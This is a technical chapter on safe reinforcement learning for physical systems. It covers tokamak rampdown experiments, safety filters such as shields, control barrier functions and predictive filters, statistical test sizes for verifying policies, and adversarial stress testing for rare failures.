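The starting current varies by chance, while the error in radiated power partly reflects ignorance of the physics. Training drew both at random and produced a fixed schedule for the current, the heating power, and the plasma's size and elongation. The schedule had to work across the sampled conditions without feedback, and the team programmed it into TCV by hand. An evolutionary method, which tries random variations of the whole schedule and moves towards the better ones, worked better for this than PPO.

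### From shot 81751 to shot 82875

Before the experiment, two pulses with an unoptimised rampdown had disrupted at about 80,000 amperes and 4,000 joules. The first optimised schedule reached its goals before the plasma disrupted, but an old software fault had spoiled control of the plasma's position and shape. The team used two more pulses to fix it.

Shot 81751 then failed because of an error that training had not included. The gap between the plasma and the inner wall differed slightly from the plan, which raised the vertical growth rate about tenfold, and the plasma drifted vertically out of control. Without the gap error, the growth rate in the planned rampdown would have been tolerable.

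Wang and colleagues added random gap errors to the training runs and optimised the schedule again. Later schedules shrank the plasma less, which kept it closer to the outer wall, where currents in the wall help to hold it steady. In shot 82875, similar gap errors caused no large rise in the growth rate. The failed shot had been the more stable of the two when the gap error was near zero, but its schedule worked well only if everything went as planned.

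This is good evidence that the missing error mattered, but it comes from only one pair of shots. The team also retrained the dynamics model on new data between the two shots, so the added gap errors may not explain all of the improvement.

On the last day, the team raised the current by about 20%, from 140,000 to 170,000 amperes, at high pressure and near the density limit. The training data contained no rampdowns from this setting. The team predicted the results in advance, and both attempts ended safely below the target current. In shot 82878, the measurements mostly fell within the predicted range. In shot 82877, TCV lost some heating power and the plasma began the rampdown with a magnetic instability. The training runs had included neither problem. The plasma did not disrupt, but Wang and colleagues call this fortunate and want future training to cover such events.

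A Mann-Whitney test compared the experiment's nine shots with the five earlier high-performance ones. This test ranks all the results together and checks whether one group tends to rank lower.

| Shots compared with the five earlier ones | p-value, final current | p-value, final energy |
|---|---|---|
| Seven, without the two used for debugging | 0.024 | 0.0025 |
| All nine | 0.12 | 0.0020 |

The reduction in final energy is significant with or without the debugging shots, but the reduction in current is significant only without them. In the comparison with seven shots, the p-value for final energy is so small that the earlier shot can have done better in at most one of the 35 possible pairings. Wang and colleagues urge caution because the samples are small and a tokamak drifts over time, for example as the condition of its walls changes. The test also measures improvement rather than reliability.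 The last five shots all ended well, but a schedule that succeeded only 55% of the time would still succeed in all five about one time in 20.

They add that the optimised schedules were fairly simple, so a human expert with the same fast simulator might have found similar ones. If so, most of the benefit came from simulating many conditions rather than from reinforcement learning.

### Generating conditions that training has missed

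The TCV team discovered the gap error when it caused a shot to fail. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) proposes a way to look for poorly explored situations during training. The paper tests the method on two simulated tasks: Ant, a four-legged robot, and CartPole, a cart that must balance a pole.

The method first trains a policy with PPO for 100,000 runs. During these runs, a second neural network learns to compress each camera image into a short list of numbers, so that similar situations lie close together. The method then collects 1,000 runs of the trained policy and uses them to fit two boundaries in the compressed space. A strict boundary encloses situations from which the policy appears safe, and a looser one also includes doubtful situations. Finally, the method searches for starting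 states whose runs pass through the region between the boundaries, and trains the policy for another 100,000 runs from those states.

The method also calculates lower and upper bounds on the probability of breaking a safety rule, with a confidence parameter of 0.001. The table gives these bounds and the average reward on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Second phase of training | Ant | CartPole |
|---|---|---|
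| None | 11–41%; 0.62 | 21–48%; 0.80 |
| Generated scenarios | 9–18%; 0.94 | 10–15%; 0.96 |
| Curriculum adversarial training | 9–24%; 0.96 | 10–19%; 0.95 |
| More PPO | 20–45%; 0.81 | 21–43%; 0.91 |
| PPO with random noise in the motion | 12–51%; 0.74 | 12–51%; 0.62 |

The generated scenarios gave the narrowest range on both tasks. Adding random noise everywhere gave a higher upper bound and a lower reward than continuing with PPO. In these tests, choosing where to add difficulty worked better than adding it everywhere.

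Upper bounds of 15% and 18% are still far from a 1% requirement. The sample size alone would rule out such a result. For $N$ runs with $k$ violations, a boundary with $n$ adjustable numbers and a confidence parameter $\delta$, Prashant and Easwaran's formula gives a bound of

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(k + n - 1 + \sqrt{2\,(k + n - 1)\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}\right)$$

With 1,000 runs, ten adjustable parameters and no violations, the upper bound on the probability of a violation is 2.0%. Lowering the bound to 1% would take about 2,000 runs without a violation. The published figures are averages over several repetitions of the training, so they are not bounds for any single policy.

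The guarantee assumes that the runs collected in training represent those in operation, and that every permitted starting state is safe. Both assumptions need checking when the training program deliberately selects difficult starts. If a lander trains mainly on gusty descents, its failure rate in those runs does not measure its failure rate in ordinary weather, so engineers must calculate the final bound from runs under the conditions specified in the requirement.

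## Safety filters during training and operation

Penalties, constraints and training conditions shape what a policy learns, but the trained policy can still give a dangerous command. A safety filter between the policy and the machine checks the command at each step, passing on safe commands and replacing unsafe ones. The policy can then optimize speed or fuel use while the filter enforces the limits.

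The filter has to act before the machine reaches a limit. In the earlier braking example, a 1,000 kg lander falling at 10 m/s needs 46 m to stop. If it is falling at that speed at a height of 20 m, it has not yet broken a limit, but it will hit the ground at 7.5 m/s even at full throttle. A filter must therefore keep the machine out of every state from which failure is unavoidable. Hamilton-Jacobi safety values can identify these states, as can the following three methods.

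### Shields

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute the filter in advance from a specification in temporal logic. They call it a shield. Their example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre per second flows out at any time. The policy must learn to save heating energy, but the tank must never overflow or run dry. After each switch, the valve must keep its setting for three seconds to limit wear. With $G$ for "always" and $X$ for "at the next step", part of the specification reads

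$$G(\text{level} > 0) \,\wedge\, G(\text{level} < 100) \,\wedge\, G\big((\text{close} \wedge X\,\text{open}) \rightarrow XX\,\text{open} \wedge XXX\,\text{open}\big)$$

Building the shield takes four steps:

1. A program turns the formula into a state machine that remembers recent valve settings and enters an error state when the tank breaks a rule.
2. Engineers write a second state machine, a coarse model of how the water level can change under each valve setting.
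3. The program combines the two into a game with 602 states. The controller chooses the valve setting, and its opponent chooses any flow of water that the model permits.
4. Working backwards from the errors, the program removes each state in which every valve setting could lead to an error or to a state already removed.

The shield permits only settings that are certain to lead to one of the remaining states. It does not let the valve open above 93 litres, because three seconds at 2 litres per second add 6 litres, and from 94 litres the level could reach 100. When the tank is low, it keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because up to 3 litres could drain away before the valve may open again.

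A shield can give the policy a list of safe commands to choose from, or replace an unsafe command afterwards. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield blocks a command only if some behaviour allowed by the model could then force a violation. The shield ignores how likely that behaviour is. The proof also fails if the model is wrong. For example, if 3 litres per second could flow into the tank, opening the valve at 93 litres could bring the level to 102.

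### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function describes the safe states with a formula, so no program has to list them. The engineer chooses a function $h(x)$ of the state $x$ that is zero or more in the safe states and negative elsewhere. The filter then permits only commands that satisfy

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$ and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. Far from the boundary, $h$ may fall quickly. As it approaches zero, it must fall more and more slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all.

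Take a vehicle at distance $d$ from a wall, driving towards it at speed $v$. The policy commands the acceleration $a$, and the brakes can slow the vehicle by up to $b = 5$ m/s². The distance alone would be a poor choice of $h$, because its rate of change is $-v$, which the command does not affect immediately. Subtracting the stopping distance solves this:

$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2b}, \qquad \dot h = -v - \frac{v\,a}{b}$$

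Inserting these into the inequality and solving for the acceleration gives

$$a \le b\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v} - 1\right)$$

At 10 m/s the stopping distance is 10 m, and the filter sets the following upper limits on acceleration.

| Distance to wall | $h$ | Limit, $\alpha = 0.5$ per second | Limit, $\alpha = 2$ per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 30 m | 2.5 m/s² | 25 m/s² |
| 30 m | 20 m | 0 | 15 m/s² |
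| 20 m | 10 m | −2.5 m/s² | 5 m/s² |
| 10 m | 0 m | −5 m/s² | −5 m/s² |

The vehicle has to start slowing at 30 m with the smaller $\alpha$, but with the larger one it can hold its speed until 15 m and then has to brake harder. If the policy commands more acceleration than the limit, the filter applies the limit. Full braking keeps $h$ constant, so it satisfies the inequality as long as $h$ is not negative. The filter therefore always has a permitted command, provided the brakes work as assumed.

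The lander's version replaces the distance to the wall with height and the stopping distance with the height needed to slow to 2.0 m/s.

### Predictive filters

A predictive filter looks for a backup plan while the machine is running. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, require each plan to end in a terminal safe set, a group of states in which a known simple controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely. For the vehicle, this could be standing still in front of the wall. At each step, the filter does the following:

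1. It searches for a sequence of, say, 20 commands that stays within all limits and ends in the terminal safe set. The first command must be as close as possible to the policy's.
2. If such a plan exists, the filter applies its first command and stores the rest. A safe proposal passes unchanged.
3. If no such plan exists, the filter falls back on the plan from the previous step, which still leads to safety.
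4. If that plan runs out, the machine is in the terminal safe set and the simple controller takes over.

Because the model is never exact, the plan must also keep a margin from each limit, and the margin grows with each step into the future. With the settings that Wabersich and Zeilinger used for a simulated pendulum, the margin is 2% of the limit at the first step, 20% at the tenth and 38% at the twentieth.

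The pendulum had to swing from hanging down to standing upright, at 180 degrees, without passing 185 degrees. The model started with data only from around the hanging position and improved after each run. After eight runs, or 30 seconds, the pendulum reached the top, and it had not broken a limit in any run. The filter intervened less as the model improved. Without the filter, the same learning policy broke the limits.

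Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that, with a chosen probability, the filter keeps the system within its limits at all times. The proof requires a valid terminal set, a backup plan at the start and a sufficiently accurate model. It shows that some level of model error is small enough for every choice of margin, but doesn't give that level. Wabersich and Zeilinger chose the pendulum's margins by simulation.

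### Adding a filter after training

The simplest approach is to train the policy without a filter and add one for operation. The policy then acts in a system it has never encountered. Suppose the vehicle's policy has learned to accelerate until the last moment. A filter that intervenes only at the boundary brakes hard for one step, and the policy accelerates again at the next. The vehicle jerks towards the wall in a pattern engineers call chattering.

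A filter can also block the policy's route altogether. If a robot has learned to squeeze through a gap narrower than the filter allows, it may stop in front of the gap and keep trying to enter, because it never had to learn another route.

In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) demonstrated the problem on a Crazyflie, a small quadrotor drone. A policy trained with PPO but without a filter tracked its reference path poorly when a predictive filter corrected its actions. A policy trained with the filter flew more smoothly and tracked the path better.

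### Training with the filter in place

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues examine three changes to training. The first is to filter every command, so that the policy learns how the filtered system behaves. The second is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each correction. Penalizing the square of the correction's size worked best in their tests. The third is to start runs only from states for which the filter can find a safe plan. For example, a vehicle moving at 10 m/s, 5 m from the wall, has not broken any limit, but it needs 10 m to stop, so the policy learns little from a run that starts there.

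Training must also attribute each outcome to the right command. PPO adjusts the probability of the command the policy sampled, so Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues record the proposed command and treat the filter as part of the simulated machine. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead advises training the value network on the command the machine executed, because otherwise the network credits outcomes to commands that never took effect. Either approach can work, but the first trains the network to estimate how good it is to propose a command, while the second trains it to estimate how good it is to execute one.

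A policy can come to depend on the filter if training doesn't penalize corrections. At 20 m from the wall with $\alpha = 0.5$, the filter changes proposed accelerations of −2, 0 and +5 m/s² to −2.5 m/s². All three proposals earn the same reward, so training does not teach the policy to brake by itself. If someone then removes the filter, the vehicle may accelerate into the wall.

This dependence does no harm if the filter stays in place during operation. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) consider a perfect filter, which allows every command after which the machine can still stay safe forever and blocks all others. They prove that the best policy under this filter, when run through the same filter in operation, achieves as much reward as the best policy that never violates a safety limit.

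That rule requires a failure probability of zero, while the lander's requirement permits 1%. In the earlier example of an engine that fails on its second overheating, a perfect filter would block fast descent after the first, even though accepting the permitted 1% could save an extra 1 kg of fuel. If gusts have no maximum strength, no command is completely safe, so a perfect filter does not exist.

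Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated car with two tasks and five training runs each. The first used a neural network's estimate of the safety value. It allowed some violations, but fewer than CPO or ordinary training that ended each episode at a violation. The second simulated the proposed command followed by a learned backup policy, and passed the command only if the car came safely to a stop. It allowed no violations in any training run, and the final policies scored at least as well as the unfiltered ones.

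A safety filter doesn't always prevent failed runs during training. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a policy learned to plan the path of a drifting car. At first, the filter corrected the policy heavily, but the car still strayed so far from its path that runs ended early. The corrections became smaller as training continued. The policy learned faster and earned more reward than one trained without the filter.

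Two recent methods learn the filter as well. *FAITH* (2026) trains the task policy through a learned filter, with no safety term in the reward. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses one learned filter in both training and operation, so the policy learns to avoid needing corrections. When the search for a safe command fails, a learned fallback policy takes over. Learning makes filters possible for robots too complex for a hand-written formula, but learned filters lose much of the advantage of a separate filter because engineers must verify another neural network.

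### CBF-RL

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, use a filter in training with the aim of removing it afterwards. Their filter treats the robot, or one of its feet, as a point whose velocity the policy commands directly. If $u$ is the proposed velocity and $\nabla h$ the direction in which $h$ rises fastest, the filter applies

$$u^{\text{safe}} = u + \frac{\max\{0,\; -\alpha h - \nabla h \cdot u\}}{\|\nabla h\|^2}\, \nabla h$$

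This removes only the excess speed towards the obstacle and leaves sideways motion unchanged. A single formula is fast enough for thousands of parallel simulations. The reward also includes

$$r_{\text{cbf}} = \min\{\nabla h \cdot u + \alpha h,\; 0\} + e^{-\|u - u^{\text{safe}}\|^2/\sigma^2} - 1$$

which is zero when the filter leaves the command alone and negative otherwise. In the navigation test, this term had a weight of 100 and $\sigma$ was 0.5. A proposal that exceeded the permitted speed by 0.5 lost about 113 points, while a full-speed step towards the goal earned 20. The method therefore still needs a hand-set penalty weight.

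In that test, a point had to reach a goal among obstacles. Yang and colleagues trained four versions and tried each in 1,000 random layouts.

| Training | Success with filter on | Success with filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and reward term | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Reward term only | – | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

When the filter was removed, the policy trained with the filter alone did worse than a policy trained without one, which is consistent with dependence on the filter. Adding the reward term removed most of that dependence. But the policy trained with the reward term alone did almost as well as the one trained with both, and the difference of 0.8 percentage points is within the sampling error for 1,000 layouts. The filter made a clearer difference when the point's motion included random errors. The policy trained with both then succeeded in 91.7%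 of layouts, compared with 87.6% for the policy trained with the reward term alone.

Yang and colleagues used the same approach to train walking policies in simulation for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, then ran them on the real robot without a filter. In one test, the robot used a camera to locate obstacles and steered around them when an operator's commands would have driven it into them. In another, it climbed stairs using only measurements of its own joints and motion. It climbed steps 30 cm high, on which the robot caught its feet and stumbled when running a policy trained without the barrier method.

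These tests show that the learned behaviour can carry over to hardware, but Yang and colleagues do not report the number of trials, so readers cannot calculate a pass rate. For stairs, they also changed the reward for lifting the feet and penalised the force on the swinging foot. If the comparison policy was trained without those changes, their absence may explain part of its stumbling.

### What remains without the filter

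Yang and colleagues prove a lower bound on $h$ for any controller that satisfies the barrier inequality everywhere. With time steps of length $\Delta t$, the bound after $k$ steps is

$$h_k \ge (1 - \alpha\,\Delta t)^k\, h_0 - \frac{\mu}{\alpha\,\Delta t}$$

where $\mu$ limits the error from holding each command for a whole step. The last term shrinks to zero as the steps get shorter, though at any fixed length it may permit a small violation. The filter satisfies the inequality by construction, but nothing forces the trained network to do so. Once the filter is gone, the proof no longer covers the robot, and the only evidence for its safety comes from tests.

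In the navigation test, removing the filter raised the share of failed runs from 1.0% to 7.3%. Alshiekh and colleagues also concluded that a shield must stay active, because penalising unsafe proposals does not guarantee that the final policy never makes them. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues note that an optimal policy would avoid every penalised correction, but that real training does not guarantee this.

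Yang and colleagues remove the filter because noisy sensors on a real humanoid give the filter inaccurate positions, while a policy can learn in simulation to act safely on noisy measurements. The unfiltered policy may therefore be the better choice for some robots, but it needs the same testing as any other neural network.

### What the filter's guarantee depends on

The main argument for keeping a filter is that engineers can verify it without understanding the policy. The G1's policy network has more than 165,000 weights, while the vehicle's filter is a single inequality. Engineers can also retrain the policy without repeating the filter's proof, although the proof depends on three assumptions.

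A safety filter needs an accurate model. If the model uses a braking deceleration of 5 m/s² but wet brakes deliver only 4, the filter still classifies a vehicle 10 m from the wall at 10 m/s as safe, but the vehicle hits the wall at 4.5 m/s. The lander's filter has the same weakness if the lander is heavier than modeled.

The second is a correct estimate of the state. If the distance sensor reads 2 m too far, the vehicle is only 8 m from the wall when the filter commands full braking, and it again hits the wall at 4.5 m/s.

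The third is that a safe command exists. CBF-RL's simple model assumes that the robot can change its velocity at once. A vehicle that kept its speed at half its distance from the wall per second would pass 40 m at 20 m/s while slowing at 10 m/s², twice what its brakes can deliver. Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, include the limits of the motors and brakes in the filter. When no permitted command satisfies the barrier condition, the filter chooses the one that misses it by the least. Their condition for one step is

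$$h_{t+1} \ge (1 - \eta)\, h_t - \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is the shortfall and $\eta$, between 0 and 1, plays the part of $\alpha$. If the shortfall never exceeds $\epsilon$, $h$ never drops below $-\epsilon/\eta$. With $\eta = 0.2$ and a shortfall of 0.1 m, a car could come up to 0.5 m closer than its minimum distance. Their filter also learns the unknown part of the car's motion from data and allows for the uncertainty, so its guarantee holds only with a stated probability.

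Engineers can turn these assumptions into a reliability figure. Suppose they have proved that the lander always touches down at 2.0 m/s or less if its mass, thrust and sensor errors stay within stated bounds throughout the descent. If these stay within bounds in at least 99.5% of landings, the probability of failure is at most 0.5%, whatever the policy does. The engineers must then show how often the bounds hold, which may be easier than predicting how a neural network behaves.

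### Limits on commands at DIII-D

Some experiments with learned controllers use a much simpler safeguard. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga et al., 2025) describes PACMAN, a software framework from Princeton for running learned models on the DIII-D tokamak. In one experiment, a policy trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator set the power of the neutral beams and microwaves that heat the plasma. The goal was to keep the plasma's pressure on target and create a zone that holds heat well.

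PACMAN keeps the checks on commands separate from this policy. Its first stage checks the measurements for errors, and a controller that lacks valid inputs gives no command. The last stage keeps each command within fixed limits, such as a minimum and maximum heating power. If two controllers send conflicting commands to the same device, PACMAN sends neither and alerts the operators. Lower layers of the control system impose their own limits.

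These rules protect the equipment from extreme commands, but they do not check where a permitted command will take the plasma. In the vehicle example, similar rules would limit acceleration to between −5 and 5 m/s² without measuring the distance to the wall. Rothstein and colleagues acknowledge that sending no command can be more dangerous than sending a bad one, and suggest that a later version could respond to faults with a prepared rampdown. That would give PACMAN a fallback similar to a predictive filter's backup plan, although the filter also checks in advance that its plan will work.

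## Verification by repeated trials

Engineers can test a finished policy without understanding its network or its training. They run it many times under randomly drawn conditions and count the failures. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of runs and on how the engineers chose the policy and the test.

### Test sizes

If a policy passes each run with probability $p$ and the runs are independent, $n$ runs in a row all pass with probability $p^n$. At a pass rate of exactly 99%, a series of 100 runs has no failure 37% of the time, so 100 good landings are weak evidence that the true rate is any higher. Bringing that chance down to 5% takes

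$$0.99^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} = 298.1$$

If a policy completes 299 runs without a failure, its pass rate is at least 99% with 95% confidence. A policy with a pass rate of exactly 99% would pass all 299 runs slightly less than 5% of the time, and a policy with a lower pass rate would do so even less often. Since $\ln 0.05$ is about −3, dividing three by the permitted failure probability gives a good estimate of the number of failure-free runs needed for 95% confidence.

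A test that tolerates a few failures needs more runs. For a failure probability $q$, the chance of at most $k$ failures in $n$ runs is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} q^i (1-q)^{n-i}$$

and the test size is the smallest $n$ for which this is 5% or less.

| Failures allowed | Runs to show 95% | Runs to show 99% | Runs to show 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 4,742 |
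| 2 | 124 | 628 | 6,294 |

The 59 in the first row is well known in nuclear engineering. The 95/95 criterion requires analysts to show with 95% confidence that at least 95% of possible outcomes of an accident stay within a limit, such as a maximum fuel temperature. They simulate the accident 59 times with randomly drawn inputs and compare the hottest result with the limit. All 59 results fall below the 95th percentile only 4.8% of the time, so the hottest one is very probably above it. In the same way, the hardest of 299 lander touchdowns exceeds the 99th percentile of touchdown speed with 95% confidence. If its speed is 1.8 m/s, the engineers also know they have some margin below the limit.

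A binomial test that accepts up to 0.75% failures needs about 4,400 runs, compared with about 295,000 for the validation step of the Bellman certificates.

The runs have to be independent draws from the conditions in the requirement. If engineers fly 299 landings on one calm afternoon, they have only one sample of the weather, even though they sample the sensor noise on every landing.

### Training beyond the requirement

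Policy A, which just meets the lander's 99% requirement, passes the 299-run test only about 5% of the time. The test limits the consumer's risk of accepting a bad policy. The lander's builder faces producer's risk, the chance that a policy that meets the requirement fails the test.

For a 90% chance of 299 passes in a row, the failure probability must be about 0.035%, nearly thirty times lower than required. Policy A could reach this by lowering its average touchdown speed from 1.30 to 0.98 m/s with its standard deviation still at 0.30 m/s, or by reducing the standard deviation to 0.21 m/s with the average unchanged. The training target must therefore be stricter than the requirement, by an amount that depends on the test.

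| Failures allowed | Runs | Failure probability for a 90% chance of passing | Average speed at policy A's spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 0.035% | 0.98 m/s |
| 1 | 473 | 0.11% | 1.08 m/s |
| 2 | 628 | 0.18% | 1.12 m/s |
| 10 | 1,693 | 0.42% | 1.21 m/s |
| 50 | about 6,320 | 0.67% | 1.26 m/s |

All five tests demonstrate a 99% pass rate with 95% confidence. A longer test lets the lander descend faster, which presumably saves fuel on every flight, so the extra runs are usually worthwhile in a simulator. The short test makes sense when each run is expensive, as on real hardware, but then the engineers need another way to tell that the policy is ready. Confirming a failure probability of 0.035% by counting failures would take about 8,500 simulated runs without a failure.

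### Choosing among candidates

Suppose 20 training runs produce 20 policies, each with a pass rate of exactly 99%, and each policy gets its own independent 299-run test. The chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0495)^{20} \approx 64\%$$

The figure would be almost as high for policies slightly worse than 99%. Testing each candidate at 99.75% confidence would bring the overall risk back to 5%, but it would take 597 failure-free runs per candidate, or 11,940 in total. Ranking the candidates on development runs, then testing only the chosen one on 299 new runs, requires much less testing. Those runs must also use new wind patterns, because a policy retrained until it passes a fixed list of patterns may have learnt only those patterns.

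Extending a test after a failure is a less obvious way to cheat. An engineer who sees one failure in 299 runs might continue to 473, where the table allows one, and after a second failure continue to 628. Used alone, each of these tests would pass a policy at exactly 99% reliability about 5% of the time. Allowing all three stages raises this to about 9%, and further extensions would raise it more. Sequential tests permit early stopping or extension, but they set stricter thresholds at each stage to compensate.

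If most candidate policies are poor, many of those that pass a correctly run test can still miss the requirement. For example, if 100 separate projects each test a policy at 95% confidence, and 95 of the policies have a success rate just below the required 99% while the other five never fail, about five of the poor policies will pass along with all five good ones. About half of the verified policies then miss the requirement. The confidence level limits how often a bad policy passes, which is different from the probability that a policy which passed is good.

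A test plan written before the first run prevents most of this. It fixes the policy, the distribution of conditions, the number of runs and the number of failures allowed. It should also specify how to count ambiguous cases, such as a run that reaches the simulator's time limit, because it is easy to find a reason to call a run invalid after it has failed.

### 100,000 simulated rocket landings

The October 2026 study *Curriculum-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robust Autonomous Rocket Landing under Atmospheric Uncertainty* ran a far larger test than any of these, flying one trained policy 100,000 times in a simulator with wind, gusts, turbulence, noisy sensors, engine lag and delayed commands. A landing counted as successful if it was within 16 simulator units of the pad's centre, with a downward speed of at most 0.2 units per frame and a horizontal speed of at most 0.25. The policy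 landed successfully in 96,656 runs, failed at touchdown in 3,237 and ran out of time in 107.

For the uncertainty from the number of runs, the study gives a 95% Wilson interval of 96.543% to 96.766%. With $\hat p$ for the measured pass rate and $z = 1.96$, the interval is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

The more familiar formula, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, gives almost the same result here but breaks down when there are no failures. After 299 passes in 299 runs, it gives a range from 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval runs from 98.7% to 100%. (The lower end is below 99% because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% of the error on that side.)

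The whole interval lies below 99%, so this policy would fail such a requirement over the tested mix of weather. A single severity number between 0 and 1 scaled the wind and the other random disturbances together. The next table gives the pass rate for each severity band, with Wilson intervals calculated from the study's counts.

| Weather severity | Runs | Pass rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
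| 0 (calm) | 15,218 | 98.84% | 98.65–99.00% |
| 0–0.2 | 17,059 | 98.82% | 98.64–98.97% |
| 0.2–0.4 | 16,936 | 99.08% | 98.92–99.21% |
| 0.4–0.6 | 16,825 | 99.01% | 98.85–99.15% |
| 0.6–0.8 | 17,097 | 96.32% | 96.02–96.59% |
| 0.8–1.0 | 16,865 | 88.07% | 87.57–88.55% |

Two bands have measured rates above 99%, but neither demonstrates 99% with 95% confidence. The better one had 156 failures, and a test of that size would need to have no more than about 147. Restricting flights to severities up to 0.6 would raise the overall rate to 98.9%, still slightly below 99%. An operator who picked such a cut-off from this table would also need new runs to verify it, because the existing runs were used to choose it.

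Of the failed touchdowns, 98.2% missed the pad, and only 491 exceeded the vertical speed limit. The policy met that limit in 99.5% of all touchdowns, which would satisfy a 99% requirement on vertical speed alone. The success rule ignores tilt, so one landing counted as a success even though it touched down at 50.7 degrees.

According to the study, its interval covers only the sampling of runs for this one policy and omits variation between separately trained policies. An operator who wants to fly this saved network needs to know its pass rate, which 100,000 runs measure precisely for the simulated conditions. But this one policy is only a single sample for judging whether the training method reliably produces such policies. By the same zero-failure rule, showing with 95% confidence that at least 90% of training runs give an acceptable policy would take 29 training runs, all of them successful.

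### Searching for rare failures

Random runs are an inefficient way to learn what causes a failure that happens once in a billion landings. Adaptive stress testing looks for such failures with reinforcement learning, but this time the learner controls the environment. At each step it picks the disturbances, such as gusts and sensor errors, and it tries to make the controller fail in the most probable way. If $x_t$ is the disturbance at step $t$, $s_t$ the state and $F$ the set of failed states, the search is for

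$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}} \; \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_T \in F$$

In practice, the learner's reward at each step is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability density. The learner also earns a bonus for causing a failure and some credit for getting closer to one. Without the probability term, it would cause failures by choosing extreme, improbable disturbances such as hurricanes.

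At NASA's Ames Research Center, Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, applied the idea to a toy model of a runway landing. A small aircraft approaches in ten steps, drifting sideways at random in each with a standard deviation of 0.03 units, and fails if it arrives more than 1 unit from the centre line. A single push of 1 unit would be 33 standard deviations, which is practically impossible. Ten pushes of 0.1 units in the same direction, at 3.3 standard deviations each, are still extremely unlikely but far more probable. The adversary learned to push steadily to the left or right, depending on where the aircraft started.

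The known failure probability in this example is about $4.0 \times 10^{-13}$. Ordinary simulation would need more than a trillion runs, on average, to produce one failure, while the adversary trained for 25,000 runs.

A search can also expose a design error. In a second toy example, from 2025, a multirotor is meant to hover over a fixed point, but a sign error in its controller leaves narrow diagonal corridors in which the controller does nothing. Testing each axis separately may not reveal that gusts along a diagonal go uncorrected. An adversary needed only about 10,000 training runs to find these corridors, while an ordinary simulation with about 10 million runs, as many as the whole analysis used, produced no failures. *Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling*, by Lipkis and Agogino, describes both this example and a new way to estimate how often such failures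 occur.

### From a failure to its probability

Finding a failure does not show how likely that kind of failure is. Suppose a search finds a pattern of gusts that wrecks the lander, and the pattern has a probability of one in a trillion. If ten billion similar patterns also wreck it, each about as probable, the lander fails in about 1% of descents. The probability of a single failing run depends mostly on how finely the simulator divides up the possibilities, and Lipkis and Agogino warn that people can easily misread such values as a sign of very low risk.

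An adversarial search that finds no failures is also hard to interpret. Engineers can bound the failure probability after 299 random runs without a failure, but not after a million adversarial ones, which show only that this particular adversary did not succeed.

The 2023 study estimated a probability by importance sampling, the same reweighting that lets engineers simulate extra runs in strong wind. At each step, the sampler added the adversary's push to ordinary random drift with 95% probability and otherwise used the drift alone. After reweighting, ten million runs gave an estimate of $3.3 \times 10^{-13}$, 19% below the true value, with a standard error of $1.4 \times 10^{-13}$.

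That is impressive for an event so rare, but the method tends to make the system look safer than it is. If the adversary has learned only some of the ways to fail, the sampler seldom visits the others and the estimate is too low. Lipkis and Agogino suggest calculating a separate upper bound from ordinary random runs. Ten million such runs without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that the failure probability is at most $3 \times 10^{-7}$. This bound is about a million times higher than the estimate, but it holds even if the adversary missed some ways to fail.

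The 2025 method replaces importance sampling with a Markov chain, a sequence in which each run is a small random change to the one before. It starts from a failed run that the adversary found and repeats three steps:

1. Change the disturbances slightly at random and simulate the new run.
2. If the new run does not fail, discard it and keep the old one.
3. If it does fail, accept it with probability $\min\{1,\, p(\text{new})/p(\text{old})\}$, where $p$ is a run's probability density under ordinary conditions.

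Over many repetitions, the chain visits failed runs in proportion to how often they would occur, so engineers can see what a typical failure looks like. Starting near the most probable failure matters because a chain that begins far away can spend most of its time getting there.

The chain still contains only failures, and one cannot calculate a failure rate from failures alone. Lipkis and Agogino therefore connect the failed runs to ordinary ones through a series of intermediate distributions. Let $d$ be how close a run came to failing, with $d = 0$ for a failure, and weight each run by $e^{-\lambda d}$. At $\lambda = 0$ every run counts fully, and the average weight is 1. As $\lambda$ grows, only failures keep any weight, and the average weight approaches the failure probability $\mu$. Adding up the changes along the way gives, in a form equivalent to theirs,

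$$\ln \mu = -\int_0^\infty \mathbb{E}_\lambda[d]\; d\lambda$$

where $\mathbb{E}_\lambda$ is the average over runs drawn with those weights, which a Markov chain can also produce.

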